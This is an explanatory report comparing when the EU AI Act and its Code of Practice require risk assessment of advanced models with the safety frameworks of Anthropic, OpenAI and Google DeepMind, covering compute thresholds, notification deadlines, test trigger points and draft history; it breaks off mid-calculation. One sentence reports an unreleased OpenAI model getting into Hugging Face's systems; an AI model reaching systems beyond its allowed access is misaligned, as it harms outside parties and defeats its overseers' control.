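# When the EU Code of Practice requires AI risk assessment, compared with developers' own safety frameworks

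## The Code, the company frameworks and the stages of a model's life

A company that trains an advanced AI model has to check whether the model is dangerous, for example whether it could help a novice build a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer systems on its own. The company could first check before training, during training, when employees start to use the model, just before public release, or only after something has gone wrong. For models that reach the European market, two sets of rules affect when it does so. The first is the EU's AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter (hereafter the Code) describes how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the Act. The second is the developers' own safety policies, which they began to publish in 2023. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible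 Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

The company policies came first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says they served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. A deadline in the Code may therefore have changed what a company does, or it may only have allowed a regulator to check what the company already did.

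### Which models the AI Act covers

The AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026) reproduces, covers any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

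Within this group, the Act defines a class of models "with systemic risk". A systemic risk is a large-scale risk that is specific to the most capable models and significantly affects the EU market, either through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. Since capabilities are hard to establish without testing, the Act adds a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total.

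A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ of these operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach 10²⁵, while ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take under twelve days. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the 10²⁵ threshold.

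A developer plans its compute before a training run starts, so it usually knows in advance that a model will cross the threshold. The Act requires it to notify the Commission once it knows this. The developer can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite the compute, and the Commission can revise the threshold.

Article 55(1) places four duties on providers of models in this class:

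- to evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including risks that stem from the model's development as well as from its release or use;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models) without undue delay;
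- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The Act does not specify when developers must assess systemic risks, and only its incident duty contains anything like a deadline. The main textual clue is the word "development". If a risk can stem from development itself, an assessment that starts at release comes too late for part of what the duty covers. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* (2025) pointed out that the Act obliges developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks without specifying how, which left them unsure whether they complied and regulators unsure what to accept.

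### A voluntary code under a binding law

The Code fills this gap, though it is not law. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that would give those who follow it a legal presumption of conformity. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) offers signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty than other routes to compliance.

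Under the Code's own terms, however, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A developer that declines to sign is still bound by all four duties and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. The Code has practical force because a signatory that ignores it loses its main evidence that it is obeying a binding law. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

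In September 2026, 21 companies on the Commission's list had signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small developers, for whom the chapters on transparency and copyright matter more than the one on safety. The list changes slightly over time, and Accexible, which was on it in April 2026, was no longer there by September. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it complies with the rules on transparency and copyright.

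Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also absent from the list of signatories. The more than 180 signatories reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) signed a different code, which concerns the Act's transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content.

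### Enforcement, fines and the 2026 amendment

The four duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine model providers for breaking them until 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

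A provider that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to make it comply with the AI Act. In late 2026, a developer can therefore have one model on the market that must already meet the Act's requirements and an older one that does not have to yet.

The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records the law's adoption on 16 June, and the final text, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared on 24 July. The law is best known for delaying the rules for "high-risk AI systems", a separate category that includes software for recruitment and education. These rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

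The main changes listed in the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), do not alter the systemic-risk class, its four duties, the fine for model providers or the transition for older models. The grace period that the amendment clarifies concerns high-risk systems. However, the AI Office gained wider powers over AI systems developed by the same company, or corporate group, as the underlying model. For these systems, it can request information, carry out on-site inspections and make a company's commitments binding.

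### The company frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a company framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September of that year. It defined capability levels and matched them with safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) later summarised the original as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Such a commitment implies a timetable for testing, since the developer has to keep measuring how close its model is to the next level.

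At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks by December 2025. Although Meta objects to the Code, it has published one of these frameworks, which commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the critical risk threshold if it cannot mitigate the risk.

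Most frameworks use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two: "High" for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for models that could open new ones. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, while a Critical model could, for instance, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. The Code has its own version, the systemic risk tier. For each systemic risk it identifies, a signatory must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

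METR's comparison shows that the twelve frameworks differ a good deal on timing. Nine specify when or how often the company will evaluate its models, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR found no evaluation schedule in the frameworks of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA. xAI has signed the Code's safety chapter, which gave it a timetable that its own policy lacked as of December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had schedules, so comparing their frameworks with the Code requires more detail.

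Their frameworks also keep changing, as the versions in force in late 2026 show:

| Developer | Company framework | First version | Version in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | 3.4 (8 July 2026) |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | 2 (15 April 2025), rewrite under way |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | 3.1 (17 April 2026) |

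Anthropic has changed its policy most often. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. That version introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which contain detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports, which quantify risk across all of the company's deployed models. Four more versions followed in under five months. Version 3.3 refined how Anthropic updates its account of an individual model's risks between regular reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps version 3.0's structure, with sections on the scope and timing of Risk Reports and on their external review.

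Google DeepMind has changed its policy in smaller steps. Its announcement of version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) described a process in which the company identifies risks, analyses capabilities and explicitly decides whether the risk is acceptable, much the same sequence as in the Code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) then added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the company's existing thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a model that reaches a tracked level triggers proportionate assessment and mitigation. The company therefore now responds to some risks earlier than it used to.

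OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), most of the document dates from 2023, and models had begun to approach or reach its critical thresholds. The announcement also followed a breach in which an unreleased OpenAI model got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

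The Code requires each signatory to have a Safety and Security Framework, a document that describes how it will assess and mitigate systemic risk. This document is distinct from a company's own safety framework, and OpenAI keeps the two separate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its public summary of the document for the Code and also serves as the framework that a Californian law requires. The Preparedness Framework remains the company's own, with its own definitions, and does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

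In April 2025 OpenAI decided to handle persuasion risks outside the Preparedness Framework. The Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework includes it. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than evaluations beforehand.

### Five stages, three kinds of trigger, three duties

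A model's life falls into five stages for the purpose of comparing these rules:

1. The start of training, including the planning that comes just before it.
2. Training, from the first large run on raw data to the later rounds that shape the model's behaviour and reasoning.
3. Internal use, when the developer's own staff and systems use the model, for example to write code or do research.
4. Release. The Act's term is "placing on the market", which means first making the model available on the EU market.
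5. The period after release, when outsiders use the model and the developer may go on updating it.

Companies divide a model's life into similar stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides it into research, internal deployment and external deployment. These stages can overlap. Staff may use an early version while training continues, and further training after release can make a model more capable than the one the developer assessed. A single test "before deployment" can therefore leave a model untested for long periods, so a developer needs a way to decide when to test again.

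That trigger can be a date, a measured quantity or an event. A date is the easiest to verify, but a fixed schedule doesn't adjust to how fast a model is improving. Anthropic's early policy set a three-month interval between evaluations, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed tests.

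Training compute roughly tracks a model's growth. Some companies have used effective compute in their frameworks to decide when to retest a model. This measure adjusts the raw count of operations to account for better algorithms. Newer training methods have made it less reliable. OpenAI noted in April 2025 that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A developer that waits for compute to multiply before retesting could miss such gains.

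Event-based triggers can catch changes that triggers based on dates or compute would miss. Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the release of an updated model may prompt a quick evaluation, as may any reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. However, someone has to notice the event and judge that it matters. The Code allows all three kinds of trigger, since signatories choose their own trigger points for the lighter tests they run during a model's life, and these can be dates, amounts of compute or stages of development.

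Triggers also differ in what they require. A developer may have to look for risks, report what it found, or stop what it is doing, and these duties can apply at different times. A rule that requires early testing may let the developer keep the results private until release, and a duty to test or report does not by itself require the developer to pause. The Code's Model Report, which covers a model's risks and mitigations, goes to the AI Office, whereas Anthropic writes its Risk Reports for the public.

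OpenAI paused some work before it had confirmed the risk level of its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, the company determined that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. It told Axios that month that it was pausing some work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account on 18 August. By then the company had paused one part of training for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting for stronger security. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation only on 1 September.

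Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High result bars deployment until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, while a Critical result requires such safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model.

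## What is due when a training run begins

The first EU deadline for a new model can fall before the model exists. A developer that expects a training run to pass 10²⁵ operations has two weeks to tell the Commission. If it has signed the Code, it must then approve a document on how it will manage the model's risks. Neither duty involves testing the model. There would be little to test, because a new model's parameters are usually random when training starts.

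### When the clock starts

Article 52(1) of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the compute threshold or it becomes known that the model will meet it. Without the second condition, a developer could train for months before it had to tell anyone. Recital 112, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, bases the earlier date on the fact that companies allocate compute before they train. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, current to 27 July 2026, shows no change to this rule by the Digital Omnibus.

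The Act does not specify how sure a developer must be before it "knows". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) partly address this. A developer should estimate a model's total training compute before starting the large pre-training run, the main run, which builds the model's general capabilities from a large body of data. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the two-week notification period begins. If it falls short, the developer should keep tracking its actual and expected compute use, during training and afterwards, and notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold or looks likely to. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

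The Commission also treats the start of the large pre-training run, not smaller experimental runs before it, as the start of the model's lifecycle. The lifecycle includes everything the developer later does to the model, before or after release. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk applies continuously throughout the lifecycle, so it begins on the first day of that run. The guidelines allow developers to combine lighter ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Under the Code, the lighter measures include evaluations at trigger points that the signatory chooses.

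How long before a run a developer can be said to know its size is a harder question. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, divided the process into six points at which the developer's knowledge improves:

| Point | Typical timing | What the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Rough model size and the most compute available |
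| Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model architecture, rough parameter count and amount of data |
| Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Tested settings and better compute estimates |
| Resource commitment | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed hardware |
| Training start | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| Training completion | Usually 2–6 months later | The exact total |

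The study recommended notification at the resource commitment stage, when the developer can reliably estimate the compute but has not yet used most of it. This leaves regulators little time to prepare. The recommendation also depends on training happening in separate runs, and a company that updates a model continuously may not commit its resources at any single point. Erben and colleagues suggested that such a company notify regulators when it commits to a training programme that it projects will exceed the threshold within a set period.

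The Commission's guidelines do not set such a stage. Their test is whether the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to meet the threshold, and they give no probability. A developer that makes its estimate in the last few days before a run could therefore notify the Commission after training has begun and still meet the two-week deadline. Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for a reply before it starts training.

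The Act is less clear about models that a company does not plan to release. It defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so a company that trains a large model only for its own research could argue that it has nothing to notify. When the duties took effect on 2 August 2025, the Commission expected notifications by 16 August for systemic-risk models that companies were already training or planning to train "with a view to placing the model on the market". Under that wording, whether a company is expected to notify depends partly on its plans for the model, which can change during a run.

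### Estimating the compute

The guidelines describe two ways to estimate training compute. One is the rule of thumb based on the numbers of parameters and training tokens. The other starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the compute in operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U the average share of that speed the run achieves. Suppose a developer plans to use 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 60 days at 40% utilisation. The run would use about 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations, four times the threshold. In the notification, the developer would give that figure to two significant digits and describe how it calculated it.

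The European Commission accepts compute estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore make an acceptable estimate of 8 × 10²⁴ operations and still use 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. This is one reason it has to keep monitoring the total.

As a general rule, the total includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. Later stages such as fine-tuning also count. A model that used 8 × 10²⁴ operations in pre-training would cross the threshold if another 3 × 10²⁴ went into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. A developer that planned both stages from the start should include both in its first estimate.

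Compute used for safety tests does not count toward the threshold, nor does compute used for failed experiments that only gave researchers information. The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. A distilled model could therefore inherit much of its parent's ability while staying below 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission could still designate it as a systemic-risk model, but the developer's own estimate would not trigger the deadline.

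The 10²⁵ threshold is disputed. Before enforcement began in August 2026, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to doing so. Erben and colleagues recommended using a compute threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would mean raising it as training runs grow.

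A developer that thinks its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class can send its arguments with the notification. It should include the benchmark results it has or expects, such as forecasts based on how performance has improved with scale. Planned safeguards are not a valid argument, because the Commission considers that a model that needs them still poses systemic risk. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the company.

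### The Safety and Security Framework

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, also requires signatories to confirm their Safety and Security Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market (Measure 1.1). They must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it (Measure 1.4).

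Both time limits in Measure 1.1 apply, so the earlier date governs. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that a planned run will pass the threshold, and uses the full two weeks to notify the Commission. Its latest dates depend on when it releases the model:

| Step | Release in the summer | Release on 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | 15 March | 15 March |
| Confirm the Safety and Security Framework | 12 April | 6 April |
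| Give the AI Office access | 19 April | 13 April |

The release date matters only if it falls before 26 April, two weeks after the ordinary deadline. Such an early release would be unusual for a new model, since pre-training alone tends to take months. It is more likely when further training unexpectedly pushes a nearly finished model over the threshold. In that case, the AI Office might receive the document only a week before release.

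The deadline also depends on the notification date. If the developer in the example notifies the Commission on 2 March, it has to confirm the document by 30 March. Prompt notification therefore shortens a company's drafting time by up to two weeks, which gives it a small incentive to wait, even though the Act requires notification "without delay".

"Confirmed" means that the document has received the approvals required by the signatory's own governance procedures. It does not need the AI Office's approval, and the Office first sees it after the company has signed it off. Signatories submit it through EU SEND, which the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page also lists as the platform for notifications, Model Reports and incident reports.

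One Safety and Security Framework can cover all of a signatory's models, so the four-week deadline matters most the first time a company trains a model above the threshold. An established signatory will usually have a confirmed framework when its next run begins. It then has to keep the framework up to date, review it at least every 12 months after a model's release, and send the AI Office each confirmed update within five business days.

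Before the first results from a new model are complete, the document must define the systemic risk tiers, explain how the company will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and describe in general terms the safeguards each tier would require. It must also name who is responsible for managing the risks and disclose whether governments or other outsiders have a say in decisions to proceed. A signatory can revise all of this later, but it must record what it changed and why in a changelog. The AI Office would be able to see if a signatory loosened a tier after a worrying test result.

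Meta and other non-signatories have no four-week deadline. They must still notify the Commission under Article 52 and report how they comply with the Act, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

### Forecasting the next risk tier

The Safety and Security Framework must also contain forecasts. For each systemic risk that has tiers, Measure 1.1(2)(c) requires a signatory to estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached.

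For instance, a company might define four tiers for cyberattacks, with its most capable model so far in the second. It would have to estimate when it will have a model beyond the second tier. It could give a range, such as June 2027 to March 2028, or a probability distribution, such as a 20% chance by the middle of 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of that year. Either way, it would have to justify the estimate and state its assumptions and uncertainties.

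A signatory always has a next tier to forecast, because it must define at least one that its model has not reached. Tiers are compulsory for the risks that the Code itself specifies, including harmful manipulation. Some forecasts will be much weaker than others, since a company that is unsure how to measure an ability will struggle to predict when a model will acquire it.

The forecasts cover the company's models as a group, so a new training run does not automatically require a new forecast. However, a run much larger than the last could make an existing forecast obsolete, and the signatory has to keep the document current. Samwald and colleagues wrote into the Code's recitals that information about future developments may change, so a forecast that turns out wrong is not in itself a breach.

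Signatories may draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts that they produce with other developers. Pooling could help with general questions, such as how quickly algorithms improve, while each company keeps its own plans confidential. The Signatory Taskforce would be an obvious place to organise this. The AI Office chairs it, and the European Commission says it is meant to make application of the Code coherent. The CADE Project's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the Taskforce met on 17 July 2026 and discussed how information on models' real-world use could support monitoring after release. The Code also asks signatories to make their best efforts to collect such information for their forecasts.

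### What companies had already promised

Well before the Code, OpenAI (2023) committed in the first version of its Preparedness Framework to forecasting how risks would develop, so that it had time to prepare safeguards. It planned research on how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, and an internal "preparedness roadmap". Its Preparedness team was to include forecasts in a monthly report to the company's leadership, its board and an internal safety advisory group. The Code sets no comparable interval for updating forecasts.

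In the 2023 policy, OpenAI also committed to acting on its forecasts. If it expected a model to reach the High risk level without safeguards, it would strengthen its security by the time the model got there. If it expected a model to reach Critical, it would have enough safeguards in place by then to reduce the remaining risk to High. The Code's forecasting measure does not itself require signatories to act on a forecast, but a separate measure requires them to act when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

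The EU rules go further in who receives the information. OpenAI's forecasts went to its own staff and board, and its policy set no deadline for telling a government that a large training run was planned or under way. The policy promised to continue government access "for model releases", which come much later. It also did not require an estimated date for reaching the next risk level, whereas a signatory to the Code must give the AI Office a timeline and the reasoning behind it.

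Among other companies, Anthropic plans ahead by setting safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels give warning before a model reaches a critical level, but only based on the abilities of an existing model. The Code requires a forecast even if no model has come close to the next tier.

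## Checks during training

A signatory has to test a model repeatedly during training but can choose when. Drafts of the Code suggested how much a model's compute could grow between tests, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each once published their own figure. The final Code contains no such figure, and all three companies have moved away from theirs.

### Lighter-touch evaluations and trigger points

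The second paragraph of Measure 1.2 requires signatories to assess systemic risk continuously over a model's whole life, using lighter-touch evaluations, monitoring after release and information about serious incidents. During training, a model has no outside customers to monitor, so most of the evidence comes from the lighter-touch evaluations.

These tests need few resources. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A script could run several hundred virology questions or a set of hacking exercises on the latest checkpoint overnight and compare the score with last month's. Samwald and colleagues give automated evaluations as their example, and they exempt the lighter tests run at trigger points from Appendix 3, which sets the quality standards for evaluations in a full assessment. Those standards cover scientific rigour, how hard the testers try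 to bring out a model's abilities, and the team's expertise and resources.

The Code suggests six ways to define trigger points, and signatories may use others:

| Basis | Example of a trigger point |
|---|---|
| Time | The first day of each month |
| Training compute | Each doubling of the operations used so far |
| Development stage | The end of pre-training |
| User access | Before another 500 employees can use the model |
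| Inference compute | Before the model may spend ten times as long on an answer |
| Affordances | Before the model gets a web browser or access to company servers |

A model can become riskier even if its parameters stay the same, through changes in user access, inference compute (the computation it uses when it answers) or affordances (the tools and permissions its developer gives it).

The signatory must then respond to what it finds. Suppose a monthly test shows that a model solves 45% of a set of hacking exercises, up from 20% the month before. The signatory could widen the assessment by testing related abilities, deepen it by trying harder exercises with better tools, or go straight to a full assessment. It must also take the results into account in its safety and security measures, so a worrying score during training may require better protection against theft long before anyone plans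 a release. A separate rule, Measure 4.2, governs whether training may continue.

A signatory training a systemic-risk model must therefore choose trigger points, describe and justify them in its Safety and Security Framework, run a test at each one and act on the results. The Code leaves the number and spacing of trigger points, and the quality of the tests, to the signatory. It also sets no score at which a lighter-touch evaluation must lead to a full assessment.

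The Code limits this freedom mainly by requiring the trigger points to be "appropriate". Signatories also commit to a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework, and under the recitals every measure is to be interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. A company whose only trigger point fell a week before release would have trouble defending that choice. However, the AI Office would have to base its objection on these general terms, because the Code gives no number it could cite.

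When a signatory next reviews its Safety and Security Framework, it must record any lapses, such as missing one of its own trigger points, explain why they happened, and plan how to fix whatever could cause more. Measure 1.2 does not require it to send the AI Office each test score as it comes in, so the results can stay inside the company until the Model Report, which comes around the time of release.

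### How the numbers left the Code

The independent experts who wrote the Code published three drafts before the final version, and each handled the timing of tests differently.

Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (November 2024) asked signatories to collect evidence "at regular milestones" during training, for example at every fourfold increase in effective compute. The draft counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training, along with pre-training. Signatories would have kept an unfinished safety report on each model and updated it at each milestone, in as much detail as the risks called for. After deployment, they would have had to revisit their risk assessment and rerun relevant tests at least every six months.

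A month later, Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) called for signatories to define milestones in advance, at points where the model could become significantly more capable. The example changed to every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute, with wider spacing early in training and closer spacing towards the end. If a model seemed to be approaching a high tier of risk, the signatory would have had to gather more evidence before the model crossed the next milestone. The drafters kept the six-month limit after deployment and proposed measuring compliance by whether a company reran all the evaluations relevant to the highest risk tier, and half of those for lower tiers, every six months. They described these targets as preliminary.

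The most detailed version was the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, March 2025), which required signatories to define and document their milestones before training started. A two- to fourfold rise in effective compute was now one option among several. A company could also tie its milestones to the development process, for instance by testing after each phase of reinforcement learning or before giving the model internet access. Another option was a measurement such as training loss, which is the model's error in predicting its training data and falls as the model learns.

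At each milestone, the company would have had to consider whether it could reasonably foresee the model reaching a new risk tier before the next milestone. If so, it would have had to have the safeguards for that tier ready in time. It would also have needed procedures, such as real-time automated benchmarks of the model's abilities, to detect a sudden jump in risk that warranted a pause for further assessment.

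The same draft ended the fixed six-month cycle of re-evaluation. The drafters said they preferred flexible triggers to avoid unnecessary work, and had added alternatives to the compute milestones to allow for technical change.

| Version | Tests during training | Suggested compute step | Repeat tests after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | At regular milestones | Fourfold | At least every six months |
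| December 2024 | At milestones defined in advance | Two- to fourfold, wider early on | At least every six months |
| March 2025 | At milestones defined and documented before training | Two- to fourfold, or a process or measurement instead | Flexible triggers |
| July 2025 (final) | At trigger points the signatory chooses and justifies | None | Separate rules |

The final Code again includes a six-month interval, but only for post-release updates to the Model Reports of a signatory's most capable models.

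The compute steps were only examples, so a company could have defended testing at every sixfold increase under any of the drafts. But because the examples were official, a signatory that tested only at every tenfold increase would have had to explain why it went so far beyond the range the drafters had in mind, whereas the final text gives the AI Office no such range.

The final Code no longer requires signatories to fix milestones before training, and this change may matter more. Trigger points are part of the Safety and Security Framework, so a signatory could move one during a run as long as it recorded the change in the changelog.

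The duty to act on foreseeable risks survived in a general form, but the Code no longer makes signatories look ahead at every milestone.

### The intervals companies once set

The three companies' early frameworks were more specific than the final Code. All three scheduled checks by growth in effective compute, but each chose a different interval.

| Company | Compute step | Time step | What replaced them |
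|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (September 2023) | Fourfold | Three months, changed to six in October 2024 | No interval for tests during training (since February 2026) |
| OpenAI (December 2023) | More than twofold | None | No compute multiple (since April 2025) |
| Google DeepMind (May 2024) | Sixfold | Three months of fine-tuning progress | "Regular" evaluation (since February 2025) |

None of the companies relied on compute alone to decide when to test. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also set a time interval between tests, to catch improvements from fine-tuning, which uses little compute. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework also called for new tests after a major algorithmic breakthrough. The companies' compute steps ranged from twofold to sixfold, which suggests that nobody knew how much compute could safely increase between tests. The later drafts of the Code gave a range of two- to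 fourfold, which included OpenAI's and Anthropic's steps but not Google DeepMind's.

Anthropic's original policy went furthest in connecting the testing interval with the design of the tests. It called for a safety buffer, so that a test would give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below a dangerous level. Suppose a model is just outside that buffer at one test, so it needs slightly more than six times its present effective compute to become dangerous. By the next test its effective compute has grown fourfold, but it is still a factor of about 1.5 (6 ÷ 4) short of the dangerous level, so the warning comes in time. More generally, if a company tests at every k-fold increase and its tests give warning b-fold in advance, b must be at least k. With a fourfold buffer and a sixfold step, a model could pass one test without a warning and cross the threshold before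 the next.

In practice, Anthropic could not be sure it had a sixfold buffer. When it reviewed its first year under the policy in October 2024, it reported that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish such a buffer, and that its techniques could not support confident predictions of that kind. It had used observation and rough forecasts instead. It considered the danger minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought it might need precise predictions later.

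The same review covered the round of tests that finished three days late. Staff had used the extra time to improve elicitation, the process of drawing out a model's abilities. Even so, some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk to the safety of its models.

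The six-month limit that followed was longer, and also looser than a calendar deadline. According to the changelog attached to Anthropic's policy, it counted "six months of accumulated post-training enhancements", meaning improvements made after pre-training. Anthropic kept the fourfold compute step.

*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that after the change the company promised only to check "routinely" whether either limit had passed. It argued for a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, who had worked on the policy, replied that they did not understand this objection. The employee also wrote that there had been significant under-elicitation, although the company's own review had called the risk of substantial under-elicitation low. They added that the models were so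 far from the thresholds that better tests would probably not have shown them crossing one.

Anthropic dropped both of its limits when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The numbers in version 3.4 concern publication, such as a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports cover released models and some that Anthropic uses internally. A model that is still in training and not yet in use does not have to appear in one. Anthropic also writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold.

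OpenAI and Google DeepMind had changed their frameworks before the Code was final. OpenAI's version 2, from April 2025, applies to new or updated deployments that have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, regardless of the compute used. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version replaced the sixfold step with an intention to evaluate its most powerful models regularly. Under the Tracked Capability Levels in the company's latest version, the result of one test can trigger the next.

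### A fifty-fold run, step by step

A worked example shows how much the choice of interval matters. Take a training run that will use 5 × 10²⁶ operations in total, and count the tests due after it passes the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Over that stretch, compute grows fifty-fold. For a company that tests at every k-fold increase, the number of tests is

n = ln(50) ÷ ln(k), rounded down.

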